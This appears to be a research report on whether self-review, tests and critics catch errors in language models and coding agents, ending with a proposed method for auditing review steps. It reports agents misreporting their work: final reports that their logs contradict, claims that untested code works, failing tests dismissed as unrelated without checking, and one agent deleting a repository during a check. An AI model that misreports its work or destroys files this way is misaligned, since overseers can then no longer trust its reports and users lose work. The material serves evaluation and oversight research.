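Models sometimes abandon their whole approach partway through a solution, which has drawn attention as a possible "aha moment". d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such changes in more than a million solutions written by small models at different points in training. About 6.3% of the solutions contained one, and the changes did not become more helpful as training went on.

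On maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's solutions were right 14.4% of the time when it changed approach and 32.7% of the time when it didn't. Part of this gap arises because models change approach more often on hard problems. Comparing solutions to the same problem narrows the gap from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't prove that changing approach does harm, since a model may change approach because its first one is failing.

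Asking the same model to reconsider its answers, whether or not it had shown any doubt, raised its accuracy on maths from 32.2% to 40.6%. It repaired 50,574 answers and broke 23,500. Repairs outnumbered breakages because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, and it repaired about 23% of the wrong ones and broke about 23% of the right ones. At those rates, review would start to lower accuracy once about half of the drafts were right. The model could find better answers on a second attempt, but it showed almost no sign of distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

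### Training inside the review loop

The most encouraging evidence comes from training the reviewer and then training the author to work with it. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) noted that a model that cannot find the flaw in its own solution can often find it by comparing that solution with a correct one. They had Qwen3-8B review its drafts alongside the correct solutions, then trained a copy to produce the same verdicts and critiques without seeing those solutions.

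They tested this reviewer in a loop of up to 20 rounds on maths problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved. The untrained reviewer kept giving higher scores while accuracy stalled, much as a rubber-stamp reviewer would. On the easier of two sets, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained reviewer and 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest science questions, the figures were 2.1% and 21.0%.

Training the reviewer only to give correct verdicts helped little, which suggests that the critiques mattered. Wu and Raghunathan tested this by giving the true verdict in every condition and varying the critique. On the easier maths set, accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the untrained reviewer's critiques than with a bare message that the solution appeared to be wrong, and the trained reviewer's critiques added another 3.2 points.

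Next, they trained the author model inside the loop, rewarding it for a correct final answer. They started from a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The table's last column is the difference between the first two.

| Training of the author | First answer right | Right after 20 rounds | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% | 6.7 points |
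| In the loop, reviewing itself | 29.8% | 39.4% | 9.6 points |
| In the loop, with the trained reviewer | 31.2% | 43.3% | 12.1 points |

Both the first answers and the gain from review improved. Continuing ordinary training for the same number of steps produced no further gain, so the loop must have provided something the standard method lacked. The second row is especially relevant to self-review because the model that wrote the answers also wrote the feedback, and it was not trained on correct solutions.

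The choice of problems in these tests favoured review. Wu and Raghunathan chose problems that Qwen3-8B had solved less than 20% of the time, so most drafts were wrong and review had few chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Comparing checkpoints on the same drafts

Some evidence suggests that checking has improved in newer models. In a follow-up analysis, Chen, Wu and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2 monitored its own work more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, a pattern they had not seen in DeepSeek-R1. This is only a correlation, and MiniMax-M2 still rarely tried to explain why an attempt had failed. Most of the other evidence comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

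A developer could test whether training improves self-correction by saving copies of a model at several points in its training and giving each copy the same mixture of right and wrong drafts. Training has improved correction if later copies fix more of the wrong drafts and break no more of the right ones, but not if they only write better first answers. Each copy should also review drafts it has just written, because Pair-SFT got better at correcting old drafts while getting worse at correcting new ones.

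To cover the checks that models make before they answer, researchers could plant errors partway through the reasoning and use copies without the planted errors for comparison. The problems would have to get harder as the model improved, or checkpoints saved later in training would leave too few errors to measure. Outside researchers can do this with open models. For the leading closed models, only the developers have the checkpoints and the full reasoning.

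## Whether coding agents' checks catch and fix errors

Most of the reviewers described so far could only reread a draft. A coding agent can also run its draft and inspect the files it has produced, which should make errors easier to find. But the agent still has to choose what to test, interpret the result and decide what to change.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, describe a task in which MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain a network address. The agent ran 39 test cases, saw them all pass and declared the task complete, but the pattern wrongly assumed that the address always came before the date. In another run, a separate reviewer tried a line with the date first, the pattern found nothing, and the agent fixed the pattern.

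Unlike rereading, running a check can also damage the work. In a task to publish web pages from a code repository, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the publishing script. Kimi K2.7 Code left its test content on the published pages. Both runs failed with extra instructions to verify the work, while the same models passed in runs without those instructions.

### Grading the first complete solution

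An agent's log shows what it checked, but not whether its work was right at the time. To find out, Luo and colleagues had three language models read each log and mark the command that first gave the agent a complete solution, which is the draft here. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official grader to compare the grade with the result of the agent's first round of checks.

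Ten models each attempted the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 three times. The table gives averages across the models.

| Measure | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Right solutions that passed the check | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
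| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

These agents did not simply rubber-stamp their work. Their average informedness was about 0.52, and when a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But almost half of the solutions that passed the checks were wrong.

The work after the first solution still raised the average share of correct solutions by 25.4 percentage points, from 31.93% to 57.34%. Every model gained at least 14.6 points.

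Multiplying each model's rates together suggests that fixing errors exposed by the first round of checks accounts for about 18 or 19 of those points. Most of the rest probably came from solutions that passed the first round and the agent later improved. The 61.43% detection rate may therefore understate how many errors agents find by the end of a run.

In another respect, the rate is too generous, because the annotators recorded an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent at first failed to notice it. For example, an agent might print a file and overlook that a required column is missing. Some errors counted as detected but unrepaired may therefore be ones the agent never recognised.

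Stronger models did not detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.60% of its wrong solutions, compared with 69.75% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, perhaps because a stronger model's remaining errors are subtler. But GPT-5.5 fixed 75.46% of the errors its checks exposed, while Qwen3.5-9B fixed only 23.65%.

Across the ten models, the repair rate correlated with final accuracy at 0.98. Some correlation is inevitable, because successful repairs raise final accuracy and a model that is good at solving tasks is probably also good at repairing its solutions.

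#### Annotators and framework

The results depend on how accurately the annotating models labeled the logs. Luo and colleagues compared the models' labels with human-reviewed labels for 20 runs. Depending on the model, 77% to 87% of the runs had the right labels for whether a complete solution existed, whether the agent checked it and what the check found. Majority voting among the three models should remove some mistakes, but 20 runs are too few to establish the remaining error rate.

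The framework that connects the model to its tools could also affect how often agents check their work. Luo and colleagues used Terminus-2, which gives the agent a terminal and requires an analysis, a plan and commands at each turn. Its basic prompt includes no instruction to test the work, so the models chose to do so themselves.

Agents also seem to check mainly at the end. In the framework that Zhang and colleagues used, agents followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of their file-editing turns with a recognisable check before the next edit.

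### How much a passed check tells the user

The 51.52% figure depends on how many first solutions were right, so it does not apply directly to easier tasks. Bayes' rule, the basis of the earlier formula for the share of approved drafts that are right, gives the figure for other tasks.

On Luo's averages, the checks pass 90.25% of correct drafts and 38.57% of wrong ones, ignoring the fewer than 1% of checks with no usable result. If 30% of drafts are correct, correct drafts that pass make up 0.30 × 0.9025 = 27.1% of all drafts, and wrong drafts that pass make up 0.70 × 0.3857 = 27.0%, so about 50% of passed drafts are correct. If 90% of drafts are correct, these shares are 81.2% and 3.9%, so about 95% of passed drafts are correct.

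| Drafts that are right | Passed drafts that are right | Flagged drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 90% | 95% | 41% |

Someone who saw only how often the check's approvals were correct would think the same check almost worthless on hard tasks and excellent on easy ones. In each row, a pass multiplies the odds that the draft is right by 0.9025 / 0.3857, or about 2.3. When 90% of drafts are right, a pass raises those odds from 9:1 to about 21:1, so most of the confidence in a passed draft comes from the author's ability rather than the check.

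The last column shows that when 90% of drafts are right, more than half of the errors the same check reports are false alarms. An agent that acts on every reported error risks damaging good work.

The table holds the check's rates fixed as drafts improve, but GPT-5.5's results suggest that they may change. At GPT-5.5's rates, a pass multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by only about 1.8.

### Why a final passing test is weaker evidence

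In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that agents' tests were even less useful for judging when the work was finished. Ten agents built 73 software features, each in 2 to 10 stages. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results.

The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of the stages. In those stages, the new code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When the last test run failed, the new code passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time.

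Timing may explain much of the difference from Luo's results. Luo and colleagues measured the first checks on a solution the agent had not yet repaired. Wang and colleagues measured the last test before the agent stopped, by which time it had probably fixed many of the errors its tests could expose. The remaining errors were more likely to be ones its tests could not find. A passing test at the end therefore gives little information about the remaining errors, even if earlier failures of the same test led to valuable repairs.

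Agents usually dismissed the failures that remained. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had confirmed this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321 stages. Many of the dismissals may still have been correct, since nearly half of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests.

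The agents were worst at finding errors from earlier stages. After failing a stage, they missed the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. Their tests mostly covered the new request. They noticed an earlier error 50 times and repaired it in 34 of those cases.

#### Tests can share the author's mistake

An agent that misunderstands a requirement can write the misunderstanding into both the program and its test, so the test passes. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent's tests addressed every requirement and passed, but the code failed the hidden tests, and the failure did not come from an earlier stage. More than half of these failures came from faulty logic or a misread specification.

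Model-written tests can also be wrong in other ways. *REAgent* (2026) counted a set of tests as correct if it reproduced a reported bug, passed after the official fix, and did not fail on behaviour that was already right. A simple prompt produced correct tests only 12.97% of the time. The paper's own method did so 23.44% to 46.41% of the time, and its tests helped the agent solve more problems even though they were imperfect.

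In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed how often agents wrote tests. GPT-5.2 normally created new test files for 2.4% of 500 software issues. When the prompt asked for them, it created them for nearly all the issues but solved 359, the same number as before. It solved 27 issues that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Two other models solved 13 and 9 fewer issues when told not to write test files. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the data don't rule out a moderate loss.

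The experiment shows that the number of new test files is a poor measure of how well an agent checks its work. It does not show that running code is useless, because the agents could still use the project's existing tests or run short checks from the command line.

One possible reason is that, for every model Chen and colleagues examined, those files contained more commands to print a value than assertions, which compare a value with a stated requirement and fail if the value does not meet it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print commands and 5 assertions per solved issue. A printed value exposes an error only if the agent reads it and realises it is wrong.

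### Learning to check one's own solutions

Luo and colleagues also developed a method for training a model to check and repair solutions. A smaller model works on a task until it has a complete solution. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, then takes over in the same environment, checks the solution and repairs any errors. Luo and colleagues keep the runs that end with a correct result and train the smaller model to imitate only GLM-5.2's part of each run.

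They compared this with training on complete runs by GLM-5.2, using the same tasks and the same number of examples. The table shows the share of TerminalBench tasks each model solved.

| Model | Before training | Trained on complete runs | Trained on checks of its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |

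Training on complete runs also lowered the models' scores by 6.4 to 25.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, a different set of programming tasks. With the new method, the changes ranged from −2.2 to +4.3 points.

In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3% of the TerminalBench tasks after learning from GLM-5.2's checks of Qwen's own solutions, and 29.2% after learning from checks of GLM-5.2's solutions. This fits the finding by Kumar and colleagues that models learn to correct errors better from their own mistakes. However, a gap of four percentage points on 89 tasks is not conclusive.

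The method improved first solutions as well as checking. On average across the three models, the share of first solutions that were correct rose by 5.5 points, and the gain after the first solution rose by 7.2 points. When revising, the trained models turned a correct solution into a wrong one in less than 2% of runs.

### Comparing instructions, reminders, gates and critics

Developers can also change an agent's checks without training it. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The designs fall into four groups:

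- Initial instructions tell the agent at the start to run its work and inspect the results.
- Reminders repeat this advice while the agent is editing.
- Completion gates stop the agent when it tries to finish and ask it to check again or keep working.
- A separate critic examines the work, runs its own tests and returns any objections to the agent.

The table shows the range of average gains within each group, in percentage points, and the cost compared with an agent that received no such help. Without that help, the models solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks.

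| Group | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Completion gates | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76× if they reject the work | 1.48–1.56× if they reject the work |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

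The critic offered the best combination of accuracy and cost. It also did best on 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, where people compared the results without knowing which design had produced them. Asking the agent to reread its changes before finishing was the least effective gate, with gains of 0.7 and 0.5 points.

Results varied widely between models. One critic design raised Kimi K2.7 Code's SWE-bench score by 20.7 points but left DeepSeek V4-Pro's unchanged. With so few tasks, small differences between designs could be due to chance.

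#### A rejection with no review behind it

Some of the completion gates give the agent a placebo critique, telling it that an automated check found the task incomplete and that it should keep working, when no such check took place. The three placebo designs raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 5.2 on SWE-bench, compared with 7.7 and 5.4 for the four critic designs.

On SWE-bench, then, a critic's real objections improved accuracy hardly more than a false rejection that told the agent to continue without grounds. The critic mainly helped there by costing less, because it could approve finished work, while the false rejection always made the agent do more. On Terminal-Bench, the larger gap suggests that the critic's findings mattered too. Like the false accusations described earlier, a false rejection may also lead an agent to change correct work.

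#### What separated the critic from the author

These results do not show why the critic helped. It was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which was not one of the seven coding models, and it always worked in a fresh context with its own instructions. The gain could therefore come from a different model's knowledge, the absence of self-attribution bias, better instructions or some combination of these. Separating them would require having each coding model review its own code in a fresh context, with the same instructions Qwen3.7-Plus received.

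Zhang and colleagues gave some critics only the task and the changes, while others also read the agent's reasoning and commands. On Terminal-Bench, the critics that read the full record produced larger gains (8.4 and 9.5 points, against 5.9 and 6.9). On SWE-bench there was no consistent difference, and on the visual tasks the critics with less information did better. Hiding the agent's reasoning therefore does not always help, at least when the critic can run the work itself.

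More review helped a little. On Terminal-Bench, an agent using one critic design solved 62.7% of tasks with a single round of review and 66.1% with up to four. Using four critics in a single round reached 65.8% and cost about a fifth less than four rounds, because the agent revised its work only once. But a second round lowered Kimi's score from 60.7% to 58.3%.

### When a pipeline accepts the agent's word

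Even a good check is useless if the pipeline never uses its result. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives a schematic example of a program that approves an agent's work if the agent's report contains the text "tests: pass", whether the agent ran the tests and summarised them correctly or only wrote the words. Another program treats a task as complete if the agent has written "COMPLETE", has no open tasks and has repeated its declaration. Neither program examines the work itself. The paper does not measure how common such designs are.

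Several studies have compared agents' reports with their logs. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks agents to build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the logs contradicted, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or unfinished work was contradicted. In four cases, an agent vouched for code without having run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, said that its program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

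A report can also mislead even when the tests passed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false or unsupported claims in coding agents' reports overstated how far the task had succeeded. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong branch, so they were missing from the request it was meant to update. Another agent's plugin passed its tests, but the tests ran against an imitation of the service it was supposed to use.

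Outright false claims of success may be uncommon. In 12 runs in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the 14 combinations of model and framework never took a tempting shortcut and then reported the job as done. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that agents had run the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable logs, though the wider study confirmed 13 exaggerated claims of completion. A pipeline that runs the tests itself on the delivered files doesn't have to rely on the agent's report, but the tests still have to cover the task.

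### Why teams of agents check less

Dividing a job among agents can leave no agent checking the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

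Across five Claude models, programs written by single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than programs written by teams. The gap was 59 points for Claude Mythos Preview but only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to attempt a fix once they knew.

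Srinivasan and colleagues estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program reduced the gap from 24.1 points to 18.4. Adding whether any agent discovered the harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding whether any tried to fix it reduced it to 3.9. Most of the explained gap was associated with trying to fix the harm rather than with testing the program. The agents chose these behaviours themselves, so the analysis does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap.

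Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything. They also tried each arrangement with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Every version required an approval, but none consistently brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

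The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams' results into the range of single agents for all five models. On the news task, it nearly closed the gap for four models but left Claude Opus 4.6 about 8 points behind. The written requirements seemed to work differently from the safety lead, because on the sepsis task they made the programs more cautious without making the teams test more often.

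## How to test a review step in a working pipeline

An engineer can test whether a review step is a rubber stamp in four steps: grade a sample of the pipeline's work, compare the reviewer's verdicts with the grades, replay the same drafts with the review removed or altered, and weigh the review's benefits against its drawbacks. The individual measurements come from medical testing, statistics and published experiments on language models. The order of the steps, the hypothetical examples, the decision rule in step 4 and the table of diagnoses are proposals, and the procedure as a whole still needs testing.

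### Step 1: log the work and grade a random sample

The log should record each item's draft, verdict, critique and final output, along with the prompts, the model version, and the cost and duration of each call. The pipeline should save each raw response as it arrives. Song audited 900 review sessions, including 360 in which a model reviewed its own drafts. Those 360 had no raw output because another session had copied the results into files, so Song could not confirm that the records were the model's own words. Another 14 sessions had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable text, and the scoring program had counted them as reviews that found nothing. Eight of the 14 came from a single condition, which made that condition look worse than it was.

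The team then grades a random sample of drafts as right or wrong. The sample has to include drafts that the reviewer approved. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 of 1,000 drafts, and 60 of those 80 were wrong, so three-quarters of the rejections were justified. If all 920 approved drafts are right, the reviewer caught every error, but if 340 of them are wrong, it caught only 60 of 400, or 15%. The team can't distinguish these cases by grading only the rejected drafts.

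Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in the men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, giving the definitive test only to people with positive results makes both the detection rate and the false alarm rate look too high.

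A team can save effort by grading every rejection and only a sample of the approvals, provided that it weights the results. In the example, the team might grade all 80 rejections and a random 100 of the 920 approvals, so that each approved draft in the sample stands for 9.2. If 5 of the 100 are wrong, about 46 of all the approved drafts are wrong, and the detection rate is 60/106, or 57%. This estimate is rough because five errors in 100 are compatible with a true share of about 2% to 11%, which puts the detection rate anywhere from 37% to 75%. If the sample contains only a few false approvals, the team needs to grade more approvals.

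It also matters whether false approvals are measured as a share of approved drafts or of wrong drafts. In the example, 5% of approved drafts are wrong, but the reviewer approved 43% of the wrong drafts (46 of 106). *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a "false-accept rate" of 2.0% for an automatic checker, which is the share of accepted outputs that were invalid. This rate is useful to someone who relies on the accepted outputs, but when errors are rare, it can be low even if the checker misses most of them.

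#### Graders that share the reviewer's errors

The best grader is an expert or a program that runs an exact test. If the team uses a language model instead, it may miss the same errors as the reviewer, and the audit then counts each error they both miss as a correct approval. Suppose 100 drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 30 of them. A grader based on the same model recognises those 30 but only 10 of the other 70. The audit then records only 40 wrong drafts, so the reviewer's measured detection rate is 75% (30 of 40) instead of the true 30%.

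Models have difficulty recognising faults in their own work. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), two models judged programs they had written, some of which were faulty but had passed an automatic test suite. The models' scores only weakly separated these false passes from genuine ones, with AUROCs of 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.64 for MiMo-v2.5-Pro, where 0.5 is chance.

A grader from the same family can still be useful. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate sessions of Claude Fable 5 checked an analysis and overturned one of its central claims. The researchers also repeated two main analyses with a model from another family, because sessions of the same model may share assumptions. A team that relies on model graders should also have people grade a random subset of drafts, including some that the reviewer and the grader both marked correct.

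Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use such a subset to correct the grader's overall figure:

true share right = (share the grader calls right − its false approval rate) / its informedness.

If a grader marks 80% of drafts as right, with a false approval rate of 30% and an informedness of 0.60, the corrected share is (0.80 − 0.30)/0.60, or 83%. The correction fails for a poor grader. With an informedness of 0.07, the division multiplies any error in the numerator by about 14. If the grader approves everything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

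The rates also depend on which model wrote the work being graded. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. Its informedness was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. A team that changes the model writing its drafts therefore has to measure both the grader and the reviewer again.

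### Step 2: measure detection and false alarms

The most important test uses errors that the model made in normal work. Suppose the audit yields 200 wrong drafts and 200 right ones, with these verdicts:

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer approves | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 30 | 170 | 15% |
| Right drafts | 16 | 184 | 8% |

Informedness is 15% − 8%, or 7 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the figure would vary from sample to sample, is

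√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 0.032.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 1 to 13 points. The interval excludes zero, so the verdicts probably carry some information, but not much. If 20% of 1,000 drafts were wrong, this reviewer would flag about 30 wrong drafts and 64 right ones. Picking 94 drafts at random would turn up about 19 wrong ones, so the reviewer finds only about 11 more than chance.

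A complete rubber stamp is easier to detect. If the reviewer flags none of 100 wrong drafts, its detection rate is probably below 3%, because a reviewer that caught 3% of errors would miss 100 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the detection rate at about 3/n after n misses in a row. Informedness can't exceed the detection rate, so it is probably below about 3 points too, whatever the false alarm rate.

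Distinguishing a weak reviewer from a useless one takes more data. The table gives the largest possible margin of error for informedness, which applies when the reviewer flags about half of the drafts. The margin in the example is smaller because both rates are close to zero.

| Wrong drafts graded | Right drafts graded | Largest 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | ±20 points |
| 100 | 100 | ±14 points |
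| 200 | 200 | ±10 points |
| 800 | 800 | ±5 points |

If 20% of drafts are wrong, the team has to grade about 1,000 to find 200 errors. If only 2% are wrong, the team has to grade about 10,000. Adding harder tasks of the same kind and reporting those results separately may then be more practical.

These margins assume that the drafts are independent. Ten summaries of the same contract may all contain the same misreading, and counting them as ten separate tests makes the interval too narrow. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that one leaderboard had too little data to separate four of nine neighbouring pairs of models, and that this rose to six after accounting for related questions on the same subject. A simple remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole contracts instead of individual summaries.

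The team should also read a sample of the critiques and credit only rejections that name a real fault. Mazaheri and Mazaheri sorted the reviewer's objections in apparent false alarms into four groups: wrong objections, objections a stricter reader could defend, unclear cases, and label errors, where the reviewer was right and the answer key was wrong. A team that finds several label errors needs to correct its labels before judging the reviewer.

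#### Adding seeded errors

Seeded errors help test for faults that are too rare or too harmful to wait for, such as a wrong drug dose. The team should seed the kinds of mistakes that have caused trouble before. These should go into the pipeline's own drafts, since reviewers may treat other authors' work differently.

Some kinds of error can be much easier to find than others. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims planted in the text of scientific manuscripts. Neither it nor the other model tested found any of the cases where the text reversed the direction of a trend. An average over both kinds of error would hide the zero detection rate for reversed trends.

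The test set also needs harmless edits, because a reviewer might reject any altered draft. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested an automatic checker on 800 outputs with planted errors and 400 valid variations. The checker accepted 3 of the invalid outputs and rejected 6 of the valid ones. Two people then examined 200 of the cases without seeing the labels or the checker's decisions. Both error rates were 2.0% when measured against their agreed judgements, compared with 0.4% and 1.5% on the full set.

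Good results on planted errors don't guarantee good results on real ones. Every review system in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did worse on real mistakes in scientific papers than on planted contradictions, so the two results should be reported separately. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) does this even though it had only 31 real errors and the interval for its main result ran from −3 to +26 points. Pooling them with the planted errors would have narrowed the interval but made the result less relevant.

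### Step 3: replay the same drafts

The team can test whether the critique improves the final output, which detection rates don't show, by applying the controls from the published ablations to its own stored drafts. The model revises each draft three separate times, once with the real critique, once with a critique of another draft of the same type and similar length, and once with only a request to revise. The team then compares the results with the unreviewed drafts and with a baseline that uses the same amount of compute.

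If the pipeline revises only rejected drafts, the three revision conditions need to cover only those drafts, but the equal-compute baseline has to cover all drafts because the review also uses computation on the ones it approves.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, shows why several comparisons are necessary. The experiment used small programming models and 290 cases that eight earlier attempts had failed to solve. Every condition allowed four more attempts. Models that saw their failed program along with its test results solved 26 cases, 18 more than models that saw only the failed program and 15 more than models that saw the program with generic advice in the same format. Models that started afresh, without the failed program, also solved 26. The test results apparently made up for the harm of showing the model its failed program but offered no advantage over a new attempt,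 which the first two comparisons alone would not have revealed.

A comparison can show a false advantage when the two sides get different numbers of attempts. In later work, İşcan withdrew an apparent 6-point gain from a method of allocating attempts because the gain disappeared when both sides had the same number.

#### Measuring random variation

A model may give a different answer each time, so some wrong drafts would become right on a second attempt without any review. To measure how often this happens, the team has the model write a new draft for each item from the original prompt. If the model solves every problem 70% of the time, a new draft will correct a wrong one on 21% of problems (0.3 × 0.7) and spoil a right one on another 21%. A review that repairs 21% of all drafts would then repair no more than starting again would. If the model always solves the same 70% of problems, new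 drafts change nothing, so the team has to measure the variation because it can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

Retries alone can account for a large improvement. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), agents wrote reflections after failed attempts, but some never received those reflections in later attempts. On questions that require combining facts from several sources, these agents improved from 36% to 50% over repeated trials, while agents that always received their reflections finished at 49%.

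Averaging over several reruns makes real differences easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that two models tested once on separate sets of 164 programming problems must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Giving both models the same problems reduces this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

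#### Comparing repairs with breakages

McNemar's test uses only the items on which two conditions differ. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) provides real counts for an example. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 786 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, and two other models then reviewed its answers. Each reviewer had answered 803 of the questions correctly on its own, so they seemed equally qualified.

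| Reviewer | Repairs | Breakages | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |

GPT-5.4-mini changed the correctness of 159 answers. If its review had no overall effect, each of these would be equally likely to be a repair or a breakage, like 159 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is

(93 − 66)² / (93 + 66) = 729 / 159 ≈ 4.6.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact test, which is safer for small numbers, works directly from coin-toss probabilities and gives about a 4% chance of a split at least this uneven. The net gain is 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 5.2.

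For Haiku 4.5, the statistic is (98 − 122)² / 220, or about 2.6, and the exact probability is about 12%. Review lowered the model's score on these questions, but the data don't establish that it would do so on others.

The same test can compare two replay conditions. A repair is then an item answered correctly only with the real critique, and a breakage is one answered correctly only with the alternative. The test requires each item's result under both conditions, because totals don't show which items differ. A team that compares the real critique with four alternatives should also correct for multiple comparisons, for example with Holm's method, which İşcan used.

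The number of items required depends on how often the outcomes differ. According to *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is about

2.8 × √(share of items that differ / number of items).

For GPT-5.4-mini, this is 2.8 × √(0.159 / 1,000), or about 3.5 points, slightly more than the model's actual gain. Under the simpler guide in *Qistas* (2026), detecting a three-to-one split takes about 30 drafts on which the two conditions disagree. If they disagree on 10% of drafts, that means replaying about 300.

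Standard sample-size calculators can underestimate how many questions a test needs. In Kotawala's example, distinguishing 65% accuracy from 60% on the same questions requires 1,028 questions, but three common tools or formulas give 515 if the user applies a popular shortcut.

The team can save effort by grading only the items on which two conditions produce different answers, because identical answers can't affect the comparison. But this reveals only which condition is better, not how accurate either one is. In Bui and Mai's study of reports on electricity demand in Singapore, two procedures disagreed on five of 48 reports. Checking those five showed that the procedures were equally accurate, but checking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight.

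### Replaying an agent's run

An agent's review may involve dozens of actions, and each can change files or data that later steps use. The team therefore has to restore the agent's environment to its state just before the review, alter the review and let the agent continue. Only deleting the critique from the log would leave any such changes in place.

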